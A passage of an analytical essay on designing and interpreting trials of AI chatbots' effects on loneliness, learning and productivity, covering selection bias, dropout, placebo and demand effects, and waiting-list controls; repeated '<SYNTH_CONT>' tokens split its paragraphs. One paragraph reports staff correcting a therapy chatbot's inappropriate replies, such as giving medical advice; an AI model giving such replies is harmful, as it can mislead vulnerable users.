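The errors are nearly equal and have opposite signs. Two questionnaires per person aren't enough to determine which row applies. Researchers in other fields are also divided. Of the 102 observational health studies that Bouka and colleagues examined, 49% adjusted for baseline, 44% did not, and 7% reported both analyses. Whether to adjust matters much less in comparisons of randomised arms, where both methods are generally valid and baseline adjustment may be more precise.

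The next table compares these false coefficients with the real ones by converting the first row's 0.065 into points on each of the trial's scales, using the spread of scores at baseline.

| Outcome | Reported change per SD of daily use | False change if k = 0.8 and q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Socialisation | −0.054 | −0.053 |
| Emotional dependence | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Problematic use | 0.040 | 0.020 |

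Selection of this strength could produce the whole association for loneliness and for socialisation. I would not conclude that it did, since both k and q are assumptions. Initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.88, which suggests a reliability closer to 0.9. A reliability of 0.9 would cut the false loneliness coefficient to 0.024, and a weaker link between loneliness and use would reduce it further.

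Another analysis by Fang and colleagues supports the selection explanation for loneliness. When they added dozens of other measures, including personality, attachment style and earlier chatbot use, the loneliness coefficient fell to 0.01, with a standard error of 0.01. The coefficients for socialisation and dependence fell much less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the added measures, such as trust in the chatbot, were taken at the end of the study and may themselves result from using it.

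The association between heavy use and dependence is too large for a noisy baseline to explain easily, but it does not show that heavy use causes dependence. People who become attached to a chatbot during the study will probably spend more time with it. The problematic-use questionnaire asks whether people spend progressively more time on the chatbot and whether they spend excessive time on it, so heavy users should score higher on those questions almost by definition.

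Ophir and colleagues would prefer readers to focus on the average fall in loneliness. But that fall is weaker evidence than the association they criticise, because the trial had no arm without a chatbot. Their better suggestion is to randomise how long people use the chatbot. Researchers can randomise the amount of almost anything, including how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, and then compare people assigned different amounts.

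### Who turns to a chatbot, and for what

The value of q may depend on what kind of use researchers count. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Those with smaller social networks did not use it more intensively overall, but they were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it, and they disclosed more about themselves.

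People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being, whereas more intensive use overall went with higher well-being. A single survey can't show what caused either pattern, but this one suggests that q could be near zero for total time and considerably larger for emotional conversations. An assumed value of 0.3 for q may therefore be too high for the trial, which measured minutes per day, although ChatGPT users may differ from Character.AI users.

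Participants can self-select the content of their conversations even when researchers assign the topic. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI only when conversations turned personal. Personal conversation may well cause the shift, but people already warming to a chatbot may also confide in it more, whatever topic they receive.

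A longer follow-up helps only if use is measured before the outcome. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. After adjustment for initial well-being and later use, initial use had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The negative associations the paper emphasises are indirect, through use at the second survey, when people who were using chatbots more also reported less time with others in person and lower well-being.

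All three of those answers came from the same questionnaire. Chatbot use may have reduced time with friends, as Zhang and colleagues propose. Equally, someone whose friends had moved away during the year might be less happy, spend less time with people and talk to a chatbot more. More frequent surveys could show which change tends to come first, but chatbot use still wouldn't be randomly assigned.

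Randomised comparisons and comparisons by use can differ, as they did in a university mathematics course. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 students to earlier or later access to a chatbot and a tool that commented on their homework. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower after adjustment for a previous exam (95% confidence interval from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher).

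Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a 3.02-point lower score on the next exam. This analysis adjusted for students' previous exam scores and their confidence in their ability, but both measures are noisy, so the adjustment can't be complete. Students sent 39% fewer messages for each additional point of confidence on a seven-point scale. Students who found the new material hard would also have had more questions, even if they had done well on the previous exam.

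Chen and colleagues think the chatbot probably did some of the reasoning that students needed to practise, and they recommend against using one as a tutor. The randomised comparison is consistent with a harm of this size but doesn't establish it. It also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the homework tool's, because students received both together. The recommendation rests largely on the association with messages, which is the less reliable of the two results.

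### Excluding people after assignment

Researchers have good reasons to exclude participants who ignore instructions or lack the basic skills for a task, but if they do so after the arms have begun to differ, they can remove different kinds of people from each arm.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, 354 adults worked through 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and the rest without help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control arm. They also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%.

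Before making this comparison, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. People who couldn't do fractions failed the first rule if they were in the control arm, but in the AI arm they could pass by asking GPT-5 for the answers. The researchers kept 185 of 191 people in the AI arm (97%), but only 120 of 163 in the control arm (74%).

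Excluding the same share of people from both arms would mean removing about 44 more from the AI arm. If all 44 had got every final problem wrong, the average of those remaining would rise from 57% to 75%, eliminating the gap. This rough calculation assumes an extreme case, since some people who are weak at fractions would have solved a problem or two. Even so, the possible bias is close enough in size to the observed gap that the first experiment isn't sufficient evidence by itself.

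Liu and colleagues corrected the flaw in a second experiment with 667 people. They screened participants on three easy problems that everyone attempted without AI, and excluded about 12% of each arm. The AI arm solved 71% of the final problems and the control arm 77%, a d of −0.20 compared with −0.45 in the first experiment. The AI arm skipped 10% and the control arm 7%, a difference that was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also screened people beforehand and found differences between the AI and control arms in both solving (76% against 89%) and skipping (8% against 1%). The two better-designed experiments support a drop in performance immediately after people lose the AI, but the evidence that they also give up more easily is less consistent.

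Liu and colleagues also grouped participants in the AI arm of the second experiment by how they said they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. The 37 people who reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control arm. The assistant is unlikely to have helped people who didn't use it, so this 12-point advantage probably reflects ability, motivation or chance. Such differences could also explain much of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, and Liu and colleagues caution that these comparisons need not be causal. The groups had similar scores on the initial screening, but its three easy problems were a crude measure of skill.

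Researchers can study people's choices without this difficulty by recording them before assignment. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The AI's support got higher ratings than the human's only among participants who had chosen AI. Because assignment was random within each preference group, a general liking for AI can't explain the result.

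Exclusions weakened that design somewhat. One rule removed conversations where either partner sent fewer than three messages, and a chatbot is less likely than a stranger to stop replying. The final analysis left out about 11% of people assigned to an AI and roughly 22% of those assigned to a human. Excluding the least responsive human listeners should make human support look better. That can't easily explain the AI's advantage among people who chose AI, but it could hide an AI advantage among people who preferred a human.

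### Dropout and intention-to-treat analysis

Participants who drop out can distort a trial's results in the same way as participants whom researchers exclude. In the invented loneliness trial, suppose the assistant has no effect, so loneliness falls by an average of 4.6 points in both the assistant arm and the untreated arm. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 users quit in disappointment as their loneliness rises by 3 points. The 80 who stay must have improved by an average of 6.5 points. If nobody leaves the untreated arm, comparing only those who finished will show a false benefit of 1.9 points from the assistant.

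An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the assistant. This keeps the arms as comparable as randomisation made them. It works best if researchers keep sending questionnaires to people who have stopped using the tool, since many of them will still answer. Otherwise researchers have to fill in the missing scores using assumptions. Counting the 20 people who quit as unchanged would only reduce the false benefit in the example to 0.6 points.

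Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 (39%) who completed the study. They excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, answered a survey more than 72 hours late, used the wrong version of the chatbot or averaged fewer than ten messages a session. The assigned chatbot could affect each of these behaviours. Fang and colleagues note, for example, that people who type may put several questions into one message, which would make the message minimum harder for text users to meet. If the minimum removed the less involved text users, those who remained would be more attached to the chatbot than the voice users. That would produce a difference in the same direction as the trial's result, which was greater dependence among text users than voice users.

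Dropout can also bias surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 answered again a year later, mostly because the others had left Prolific, the platform used to recruit them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The survey makes heavy use look worse than it is if the heavy users who dropped out were mostly thriving, and better if they were mostly struggling.

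Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and uses it to adjust the main results. The correction is most convincing when it includes a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For this they used the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted return and has no obvious link to well-being. This is a sensible choice, but the outcomes of the people who left are still unknown.

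Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering an assistant, which can differ from the effect of using it. In Chen and colleagues' course, only 59 of the 75 students with early access used either tool during that period. If access made no difference to the other 16, dividing the intention-to-treat estimates by the share who used the tools gives the average effect on those who did, a gain of about 3.3 points on homework and a loss of about 3.1 on the exam. Unlike a direct comparison of users with non-users, this calculation does not require the two groups to have been alike to begin with. The confidence intervals widen in the same proportion, so the effect on the exam remains uncertain.

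## Expecting help from AI and guessing what the study wants

Random assignment and complete follow-up make the people in each arm of a trial similar, but their expectations can still differ between arms once they know whether they have a chatbot or a word game.

### How belief changes a result

Expecting help from AI can make people work harder or less hard. A student who trusts an AI tutor may study longer because passing now seems possible, or study less because the tutor can explain everything again the night before the exam. Confidence also helps some people persist with a hard problem and makes others reckless. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Villa and colleagues in which high expectations of a supposed AI enhancement led people to make riskier decisions.

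Trust also affects how carefully people check an assistant's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who looks for errors in AI drafts and stops when further checking no longer seems worth the time. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, and suppose the worker thinks errors are m times rarer than they are. As long as the worker still does some checking, the misplaced trust costs

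κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, including the time someone later spends dealing with the errors that got through. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes and m is 10. The trusting worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner than one who knows the true error rate, but the total cost is 33.5 minutes higher. A study that timed only the worker would record a benefit.

Belief can change what people notice as well as what they do. Someone who expects a chatbot to cheer them up may remember two good evenings from the past week and forget the bad ones. When asked how often they feel low, they may also tick "sometimes" where they would have ticked "often" a month earlier, even though they feel no different.

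Demand characteristics depend on what participants think the researchers hope to find. A participant who expects no help from a chatbot can still report feeling better out of politeness, while one with high hopes for it can have no idea what the study is testing. Hiding the hypothesis therefore reduces demand characteristics but doesn't change how much participants expect the chatbot to help. Measuring exam scores or working time instead of opinions removes polite answers, but participants who want to please the researchers can still try harder.

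### Experiments with no AI in them

To study the effect of belief alone, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is none. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did this with scrambled-word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In their first experiment, they recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255. One group read that the system would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, another that an AI would adjust it based on stress detected through the webcam, and a third that the difficulty would not adjust. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles.

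Only the description based on mistakes significantly raised expectations. The groups solved 71.1%, 67.6% and 70.6% of the puzzles respectively, and neither sham-AI group differed significantly from the third group.

The second experiment recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without. This time the webcam AI raised expectations. Kloft and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a laboratory. Participants saw one of two letters for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to identify it. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. One group read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other read that it had worsened performance and increased stress.

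In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. ("AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains.) Each student used the mouse under three descriptions: no AI, an AI that predicted movements, and an AI that read signals from the body. A supervisor read the descriptions aloud, and the researchers staged a small connection error to make the story convincing.

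| Experiment | What people expected or estimated, sham AI v. no AI | What researchers measured, sham AI v. no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 24.4 v. 21.1 puzzles solved out of 40 | 61.2% v. 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | 142 v. 130 letters correct out of 200 | 90.1% v. 89.4% correct; 604 v. 611 milliseconds |
| von Felten and colleagues | 5.6 v. 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.6 v. 5.5 bits per second (speed and accuracy combined) |

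In the word puzzles, people's forecasts of how they would do with the sham AI were almost exactly right, since 61.2% of 40 is 24.5. They underestimated how well they would do without it. Afterwards, they still rated their performance as higher with the AI.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people whose expectations rose most with the AI tended to gain most from it (r = 0.28). They take this as partial support for the idea that belief affects performance. However, everyone solved practice puzzles before they began, and someone whose practice went well before one set may have both expected more from that set and done better on it.

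Of the three experiments, only the letter experiment reported a gain in measured performance, and the gain appeared whichever description people had read. The evidence for this gain is weaker than Kloft and colleagues' main analysis suggests. That analysis allows for differences in people's overall speed but apparently not in how much the sham AI changed it, so it treats thousands of key presses from 58 people as more independent than they are. The average change in speed was only 0.12 of the standard deviation of individual changes. Multiplying by the square root of 58 gives a t statistic of about 0.9, which is far from significant.

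Belief is also an uncertain explanation for the gain. Only 27 of the 64 people in the full sample said they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect did not depend on how much people believed. But the researchers asked this after revealing the deception, and few people like to admit they were fooled.

The results of the three experiments are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. In the second word-puzzle experiment, the statistics are compatible with performance between about 5 percentage points worse and 6 points better with the sham AI. In the mouse experiment, they make a gain of more than about 4% unlikely. Kloft and colleagues' gain of roughly 1% in speed is within both ranges. Believing that an AI is helping therefore probably changes measured performance in short laboratory tasks by a few per cent at most, and possibly not at all.

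That conclusion may not extend to work where people can choose how much effort to make over days or weeks. It applies even less to outcomes such as loneliness, which researchers measure only by asking people. Self-ratings were less consistent than measured performance across these experiments. People rated their own performance higher after the sham webcam AI, but standard questionnaires on workload and usability showed no reliable difference between the versions of the mouse. But in interviews, many of the same students called the mouse with predictive AI smoother or faster, and one liked not having to move their hand as far.

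Some of the reported optimism could be a demand effect. Von Felten and colleagues asked people how well they would do right after describing an impressive technology to them, so anyone who wanted to be agreeable knew to say they would do well.

### Developers who felt faster

People who use a real assistant can compare their beliefs with experience and still be wrong. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

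Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and outside experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, with screen recordings as a partial check. If their faith in AI biased these reports, it most likely shortened the times for tasks done with AI, so it can't easily explain the slowdown. Adding up hours is also easier than judging how long the same work would have taken without AI, which the final estimate required. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

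Optimism may have caused part of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI when it was available, and Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the factors that probably contributed. Demand characteristics may also have contributed, since some developers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment. But those developers slowed down about as much as the ones who reported normal use.

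Lijo's reanalysis of the same data gives a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the effect. It also finds that, because nobody did the same task twice, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. So a developer who remembers AI saving an hour on a particular bug may well be right.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because developers' expectations of AI had begun to affect who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants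 held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

People's own estimates remain much higher. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured productivity and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. If METR is right, what people have heard about a research question can change their answers considerably.

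One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone some AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The outcome is the program's running time, so polite answers can't affect it. But people who know they have the stronger model may still persist longer, and comparing two models doesn't measure how much either improves on working without AI.

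### Crossing what people get with what they are told

Researchers can separate an assistant's effect from the effect of believing in it by randomising both. In the invented loneliness trial, the assistant beat the sham chat by 1.0 point, and an earlier example supposed that 0.6 of this came from people expecting less of the sham chat. The trial could have measured that share by giving each chatbot to two groups and describing it differently to each:

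| Average fall in loneliness | Told "a new assistant for loneliness" | Told "a basic chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Got the assistant | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Got the sham chat | 7.6 | 7.0 |

The difference within each column, 0.4 points, is the effect of the assistant's behaviour. The difference within each row, 0.6 points, is the effect of the description. Researchers running an ordinary trial would compare only the 8.0 with the 7.0 and attribute the full 1.0-point difference to the assistant.

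Comparing the four groups also shows whether the two effects add up. If the description made a difference of 0.6 points with the sham chat but 1.5 with the assistant, people would be getting more from the assistant when they believed in it, perhaps because they told it more. The jaw-pain trial by Lund and colleagues used this design with lidocaine and found that the two effects did not quite add up to the total. The sham-AI experiments could not test whether the effects add up, because they included only the groups in the bottom row. Von Felten and colleagues left out a working AI on purpose, partly because experience with it could have influenced how people used the mouse under the other descriptions.

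The design works only if participants believe false labels. A developer would notice being given a coding assistant, but written replies are easy to relabel. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak gave people replies written by a human or an AI and labelled each as human or AI. Replies written by the AI made people feel more heard, while the AI label made them feel less heard. A study with only accurate labels would have combined the two effects and could have found no difference between human and AI.

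Rubin, Li and colleagues confirmed the penalty in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Across nine studies, people found AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had sent them.

Calling a system "AI" can raise some outcomes in a study, lower others and leave others unchanged. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people judged the same system to be more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer". In some settings, the "AI" label also made the system seem less fair or trustworthy. Von Felten and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Leffrang and Mueller called an ordinary statistical model "AI". The label changed people's opinion of the model but not how far they followed its advice.

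Labeling a reply as written by a person or an AI can affect readers in ways other than changing their expectations. A reply from a person means that somebody took a few minutes to write it, which may comfort the reader more than the wording does. Whether researchers should subtract the label's effect depends on their claim. They should subtract it if they claim that an AI writes better replies, but not if they claim that AI company comforts people who know it is AI, because the label is then part of what they are testing.

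### Expecting harm

Negative expectations can worsen people's outcomes, which medical researchers call a nocebo effect. Kloft and colleagues tried to produce one by describing their sham AI as unreliable, risky and stressful, but participants still expected to do better with it. They then gave the negative description to 95 people online and asked only about expectations, analysing the answers of 90. Half of the participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue.

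People who did not have to pass the check expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to pass expected only about 3 more, which was not distinguishable from zero, though they still expected to be faster. Some of the people who stayed optimistic after the warning had evidently not taken it in. Nobody in this follow-up did the letter task, so the follow-up can't show whether lower expectations would have worsened performance.

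Kloft and colleagues cite a video game experiment by Halbhuber and colleagues, who varied what they told players about latency, the delay between pressing a button and seeing the result. Players with negative expectations performed worse and enjoyed the game less.

Studies of harm from chatbots may be especially exposed to this problem, because many rely on self-reports and a worrying hypothesis is easy to guess. Suppose researchers recruit with a poster asking "Is your chatbot making you lonely?" and then assign people to a chatbot or a word game. People in both arms have read the poster, but only those given a chatbot have reason to worry that it is making them lonely. If that worry adds a point to their loneliness scores, the trial will show a harm that would not have appeared with a neutral poster. Randomisation can't remove this bias, because the poster raises scores only in the chatbot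 arm. Disappointment in the comparison group, for example among people put on a waiting list, can instead make the chatbot look better than it is.

But a poor rating may not come from a negative belief. Students gave the mouse with the supposed body sensor a usability score of 73 out of 100, compared with 83 for the ordinary mouse. The difference among the three versions was significant in one statistical test but not in another that suited the data better. The students also had to keep their left hand on a sensor while they clicked, which would annoy most people whatever they believed about AI.

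### Recording expectations, guesses and demand

Researchers should ask people in every arm how much they expect to improve on the outcome the study will measure. General enthusiasm for AI is a poor substitute, since someone can admire a chatbot and still doubt that it will make them less lonely. The best time to ask is after people learn what they will be using but before they use it. Asking again after the first session shows whether the assistant has disappointed them. In the first word-puzzle experiment, average performance ratings fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale once people had tried the puzzles.

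If participants are not supposed to know their arm, researchers can ask them to guess it. A simple index for each arm is the share who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. Suppose that in both arms, 70% of people think they have the assistant, 20% think they have the sham chat and 10% don't know. The index is 0.5 in the assistant arm and −0.5 in the sham arm. Belief is the same in both arms, so the 0.5 does not by itself show that blinding failed.

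If this question is asked at the end of the study, people may guess that they had the real assistant because they feel better, so correct guesses can result from the assistant's benefit. A guess after the first session is less likely to be affected by this. Asking people why they chose their answer helps to distinguish those who noticed something about the chatbot from those who inferred their answer from their mood.

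Researchers can estimate demand effects by creating them deliberately. Within each arm, they tell some randomly chosen participants that they expect a large fall in loneliness and others that they expect a small one. Suppose these hints move the reported average in each arm of the invented trial by 0.3 points up or down. The assistant arm then ranges from 7.7 to 8.3 and the sham arm from 6.7 to 7.3. Even if demand effects pushed the two arms in opposite directions, the assistant's true advantage would lie between 0.4 and 1.6 points. These bounds hold only if the hints are at least as strong as any cues already in the study.

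De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth proposed this method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). They applied it to 11 standard tasks, and the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. These bounds are modest, but the assistant's advantage over the sham chat in the invented trial is only 0.1.

### Why adjusting afterwards does not work

Being assigned to the assistant changes people's expectations. If researchers add measured expectations to the regression and report the effect of the assistant "adjusted for expectancy", they are therefore comparing different kinds of people who happen to give the same rating in different arms.

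Suppose half of the participants in a trial are sceptics and half are enthusiasts, and the enthusiasts recover from loneliness faster because of their temperament. Suppose also that neither the assistant nor the participants' expectations have any effect.

| | Sceptics | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation rating in the comparison arm | 3 | 5 |
| Expectation rating in the assistant arm | 5 | 7 |
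| Fall in loneliness in either arm | 4 points | 6 points |

Loneliness falls by an average of 5 points in both arms, so the plain comparison correctly shows no effect. An adjusted comparison matches people who gave a rating of 5, so it compares sceptics who had the assistant with enthusiasts who didn't. The sceptics improved by 4 points and the enthusiasts by 6, so the assistant appears to do 2 points of harm.

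With other assumptions, the error could go the other way. Expectation ratings are also noisy, so adjusting for them removes only part of any real expectancy effect. A rating given after a week of use partly reflects how much the assistant has already helped, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect researchers want to measure. Researchers can safely adjust for expectations recorded before assignment, but those are similar in the two arms on average, and adjusting for them doesn't correct for what people come to believe once they know their arm.

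An active comparator controls for expectations only if people expect as much from it as from the treatment. Boot, Simons and colleagues made this argument in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013), using research on whether action video games improve attention and vision. Trials in that field often gave the comparison group a slower game, such as Tetris. Boot and colleagues showed clips of the games and the tests to people, who expected the action game to bring more improvement on the same tests where trials had reported it. The comparison groups in those trials were as busy as the action gamers but had less reason to expect better scores.

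The same doubt applies to Heffner and colleagues' finding that people felt happier after chatting with an AI than after writing in a journal. Participants may have expected less from journaling because it is familiar. A researcher planning a similar trial could first describe both activities to a separate group of people and ask how much each would improve their mood. If the group expected less from journaling, the researcher could rewrite its description or choose another activity, then ask a new group before enrolling anyone.

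## Comparison groups that do not use a chatbot

Heffner and colleagues gave their comparison group a journal, but many researchers give theirs nothing, which costs less and tests something different. In an assessment-only arm, people fill in the questionnaires and know that the study will offer them nothing more. People on a waiting list fill in the same questionnaires, but the researchers have promised them the chatbot later. People in a usual-care arm have more support, because they can see a doctor, go to therapy or use any other help they normally would.

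### What an untreated arm removes

As in the invented trial, subtracting the untreated arm's change removes regression to the mean, natural recovery and most of the effect of repeated questioning. Together these can make up a large part of an apparent benefit. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials that compared a treatment with both a placebo and no treatment. In that analysis, spontaneous change accounted for 35% of the improvement in depression. In the other conditions, its share ranged from 25% (acute pain) to 45% (nausea).

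Research on people waiting for psychotherapy shows how much it can matter to subtract the comparison group's improvement. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* reviewed eight studies that gave them a digital program to use while they waited. In seven of the studies, depression and anxiety fell among the program's users, on average by a moderate amount. Only one study found that the program's users did better than a comparison group. Many participants hardly used the programs, so the review doesn't show how well they work for people who use them more.

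### What it leaves in the difference

Unlike people in an untreated arm, chatbot users get attention, a routine, an expectation of benefit and some form of conversation. Comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the chatbot's own behaviour. The same is true of novelty, which can lift people's mood for a while and may not wear off before a short trial ends.

People may also behave differently because they know researchers are studying them, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. Some of this cancels out, since both arms know they are in a study. But people whose chats researchers can read are watched much more closely than people who fill in a form every two weeks.

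A 2025 trial compared Therabot, a chatbot that uses generative AI to treat mental health problems, with a waiting list over four weeks. According to Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, the 210 participants had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

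Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. They could not do the same for people on the waiting list, who had no conversations to read. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its human supervision together. The result would be useful to a clinic that planned to supervise Therabot in the same way. It is weaker evidence about an app that people use without supervision, and it can't show that Therabot's therapeutic method caused the effect.

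In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie, on 486 students at three American colleges. Half were told to use the app at least twice a week, and the rest went on a waiting list. Over six weeks of the autumn term, loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students were making friends. It fell slightly faster in the group with the app.

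By the sixth week, positive feelings were also higher in the app arm (d = 0.33), but depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly. The evidence for the benefits is fairly weak. Cachia and colleagues tested about a dozen main outcomes. The arms changed differently on six of them, with p-values between 0.020 and 0.047, none of which would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

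Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that a feeling of being supported, or demand characteristics, could explain some of the benefits. They cite students' written comments as evidence of real engagement, since 58% of the answers about using the app mentioned better well-being. But students who felt better because of the attention, or who wanted to please the researchers, would have written similar comments. Sunnie also directed students to activities such as paying someone a compliment or taking a walk, so a comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversations and how much from the activities.

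A simple daily email can equalise part of the attention that the chatbot and comparison groups receive. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (Tong, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Hong Kong that assigned 285 adults to a waiting list or to ten scripted chatbots, one a day, on subjects such as stress and anger. After a low completion rate in the first batch of participants, the researchers sent a daily reminder email to everyone in the second batch, including the people on the waiting list.

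After ten days, depression had fallen more in the chatbot arm (d = 0.26), but the difference was no longer significant at a later follow-up. This could be because the novelty wore off or because people forgot the exercises once the daily sessions ended.

Tong and colleagues also found a clear difference between the chatbot users and the waiting list in people's intention to look after their mental health online. One of the three questions measuring this intention asked how likely people were to use the online program in the next week. People on the waiting list couldn't open the chatbots yet, so they had a good reason to give a low answer whatever they thought about self-care.

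### Whether waiting holds people back

Being put on a waiting list may itself slow people's improvement. Someone who expects a free app in six weeks might put off joining a club or looking for a therapist. If such delays reduced the fall in the invented trial's untreated arm from 4.6 points to 3.6, the assistant's advantage would rise from 3.4 points to 4.4, even though its users had improved no more than before.

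Psychotherapy has had far more trials than chatbots, so it offers a better test of this idea. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 333 trials. Therapy's average advantage was 0.95 over a waiting list and 0.63 over usual care (both g). They then looked at change within the arms:

| | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
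|---|---|---|
| Advantage of therapy over the comparison group | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Improvement within the comparison group | 0.37 | 0.64 |

People who received therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, so most of the gap seems to come from the comparison groups. Adjusting for differences between the trials, such as how they recruited patients, did not remove the gap.

This is what we should see if people on waiting lists postpone helping themselves. But usual care can include antidepressants and regular visits to a doctor, so those patients may have improved more because they received treatment. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that waiting lists exaggerate the effect of therapy and that researchers should avoid them. That is sound advice for measuring what therapy adds to ordinary care, but a comparison with usual care could understate the effect of therapy relative to no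 treatment.

People who know they will get no treatment are a more informative comparison, because they have nothing to wait for. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes a review by Mohr and colleagues in which therapy had a larger advantage over waiting lists than over no treatment. That supports the idea of postponement, although the trials enrolled different people. The same review found large advantages over usual care, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Cuijpers and colleagues, but usual care may have meant very little care in many of the older trials.

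Some researchers even suspect that being on a waiting list makes people worse. *A dialectical behavior therapy skills training smartphone app for recurrent binge eating* reports that the average number of binges in its waiting-list group rose from 14 to 18 in six weeks, and says this may have inflated the app's apparent benefit. Depressed people on waiting lists usually improve, as the 0.37 shows, so waiting probably does no more than slow their recovery. Researchers could test this by telling some randomly chosen participants that they will get the chatbot later and others that they won't get it at all. If waiting holds people back, those promised the chatbot should improve less.

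Even if waiting harms participants, a waiting list is sometimes the right comparison. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* points out that long waits for treatment are normal in Britain's National Health Service. If a health service is considering a chatbot for people who would otherwise wait months for treatment, any harm from waiting is part of what the chatbot might prevent.

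### Comparison groups that find their own chatbot

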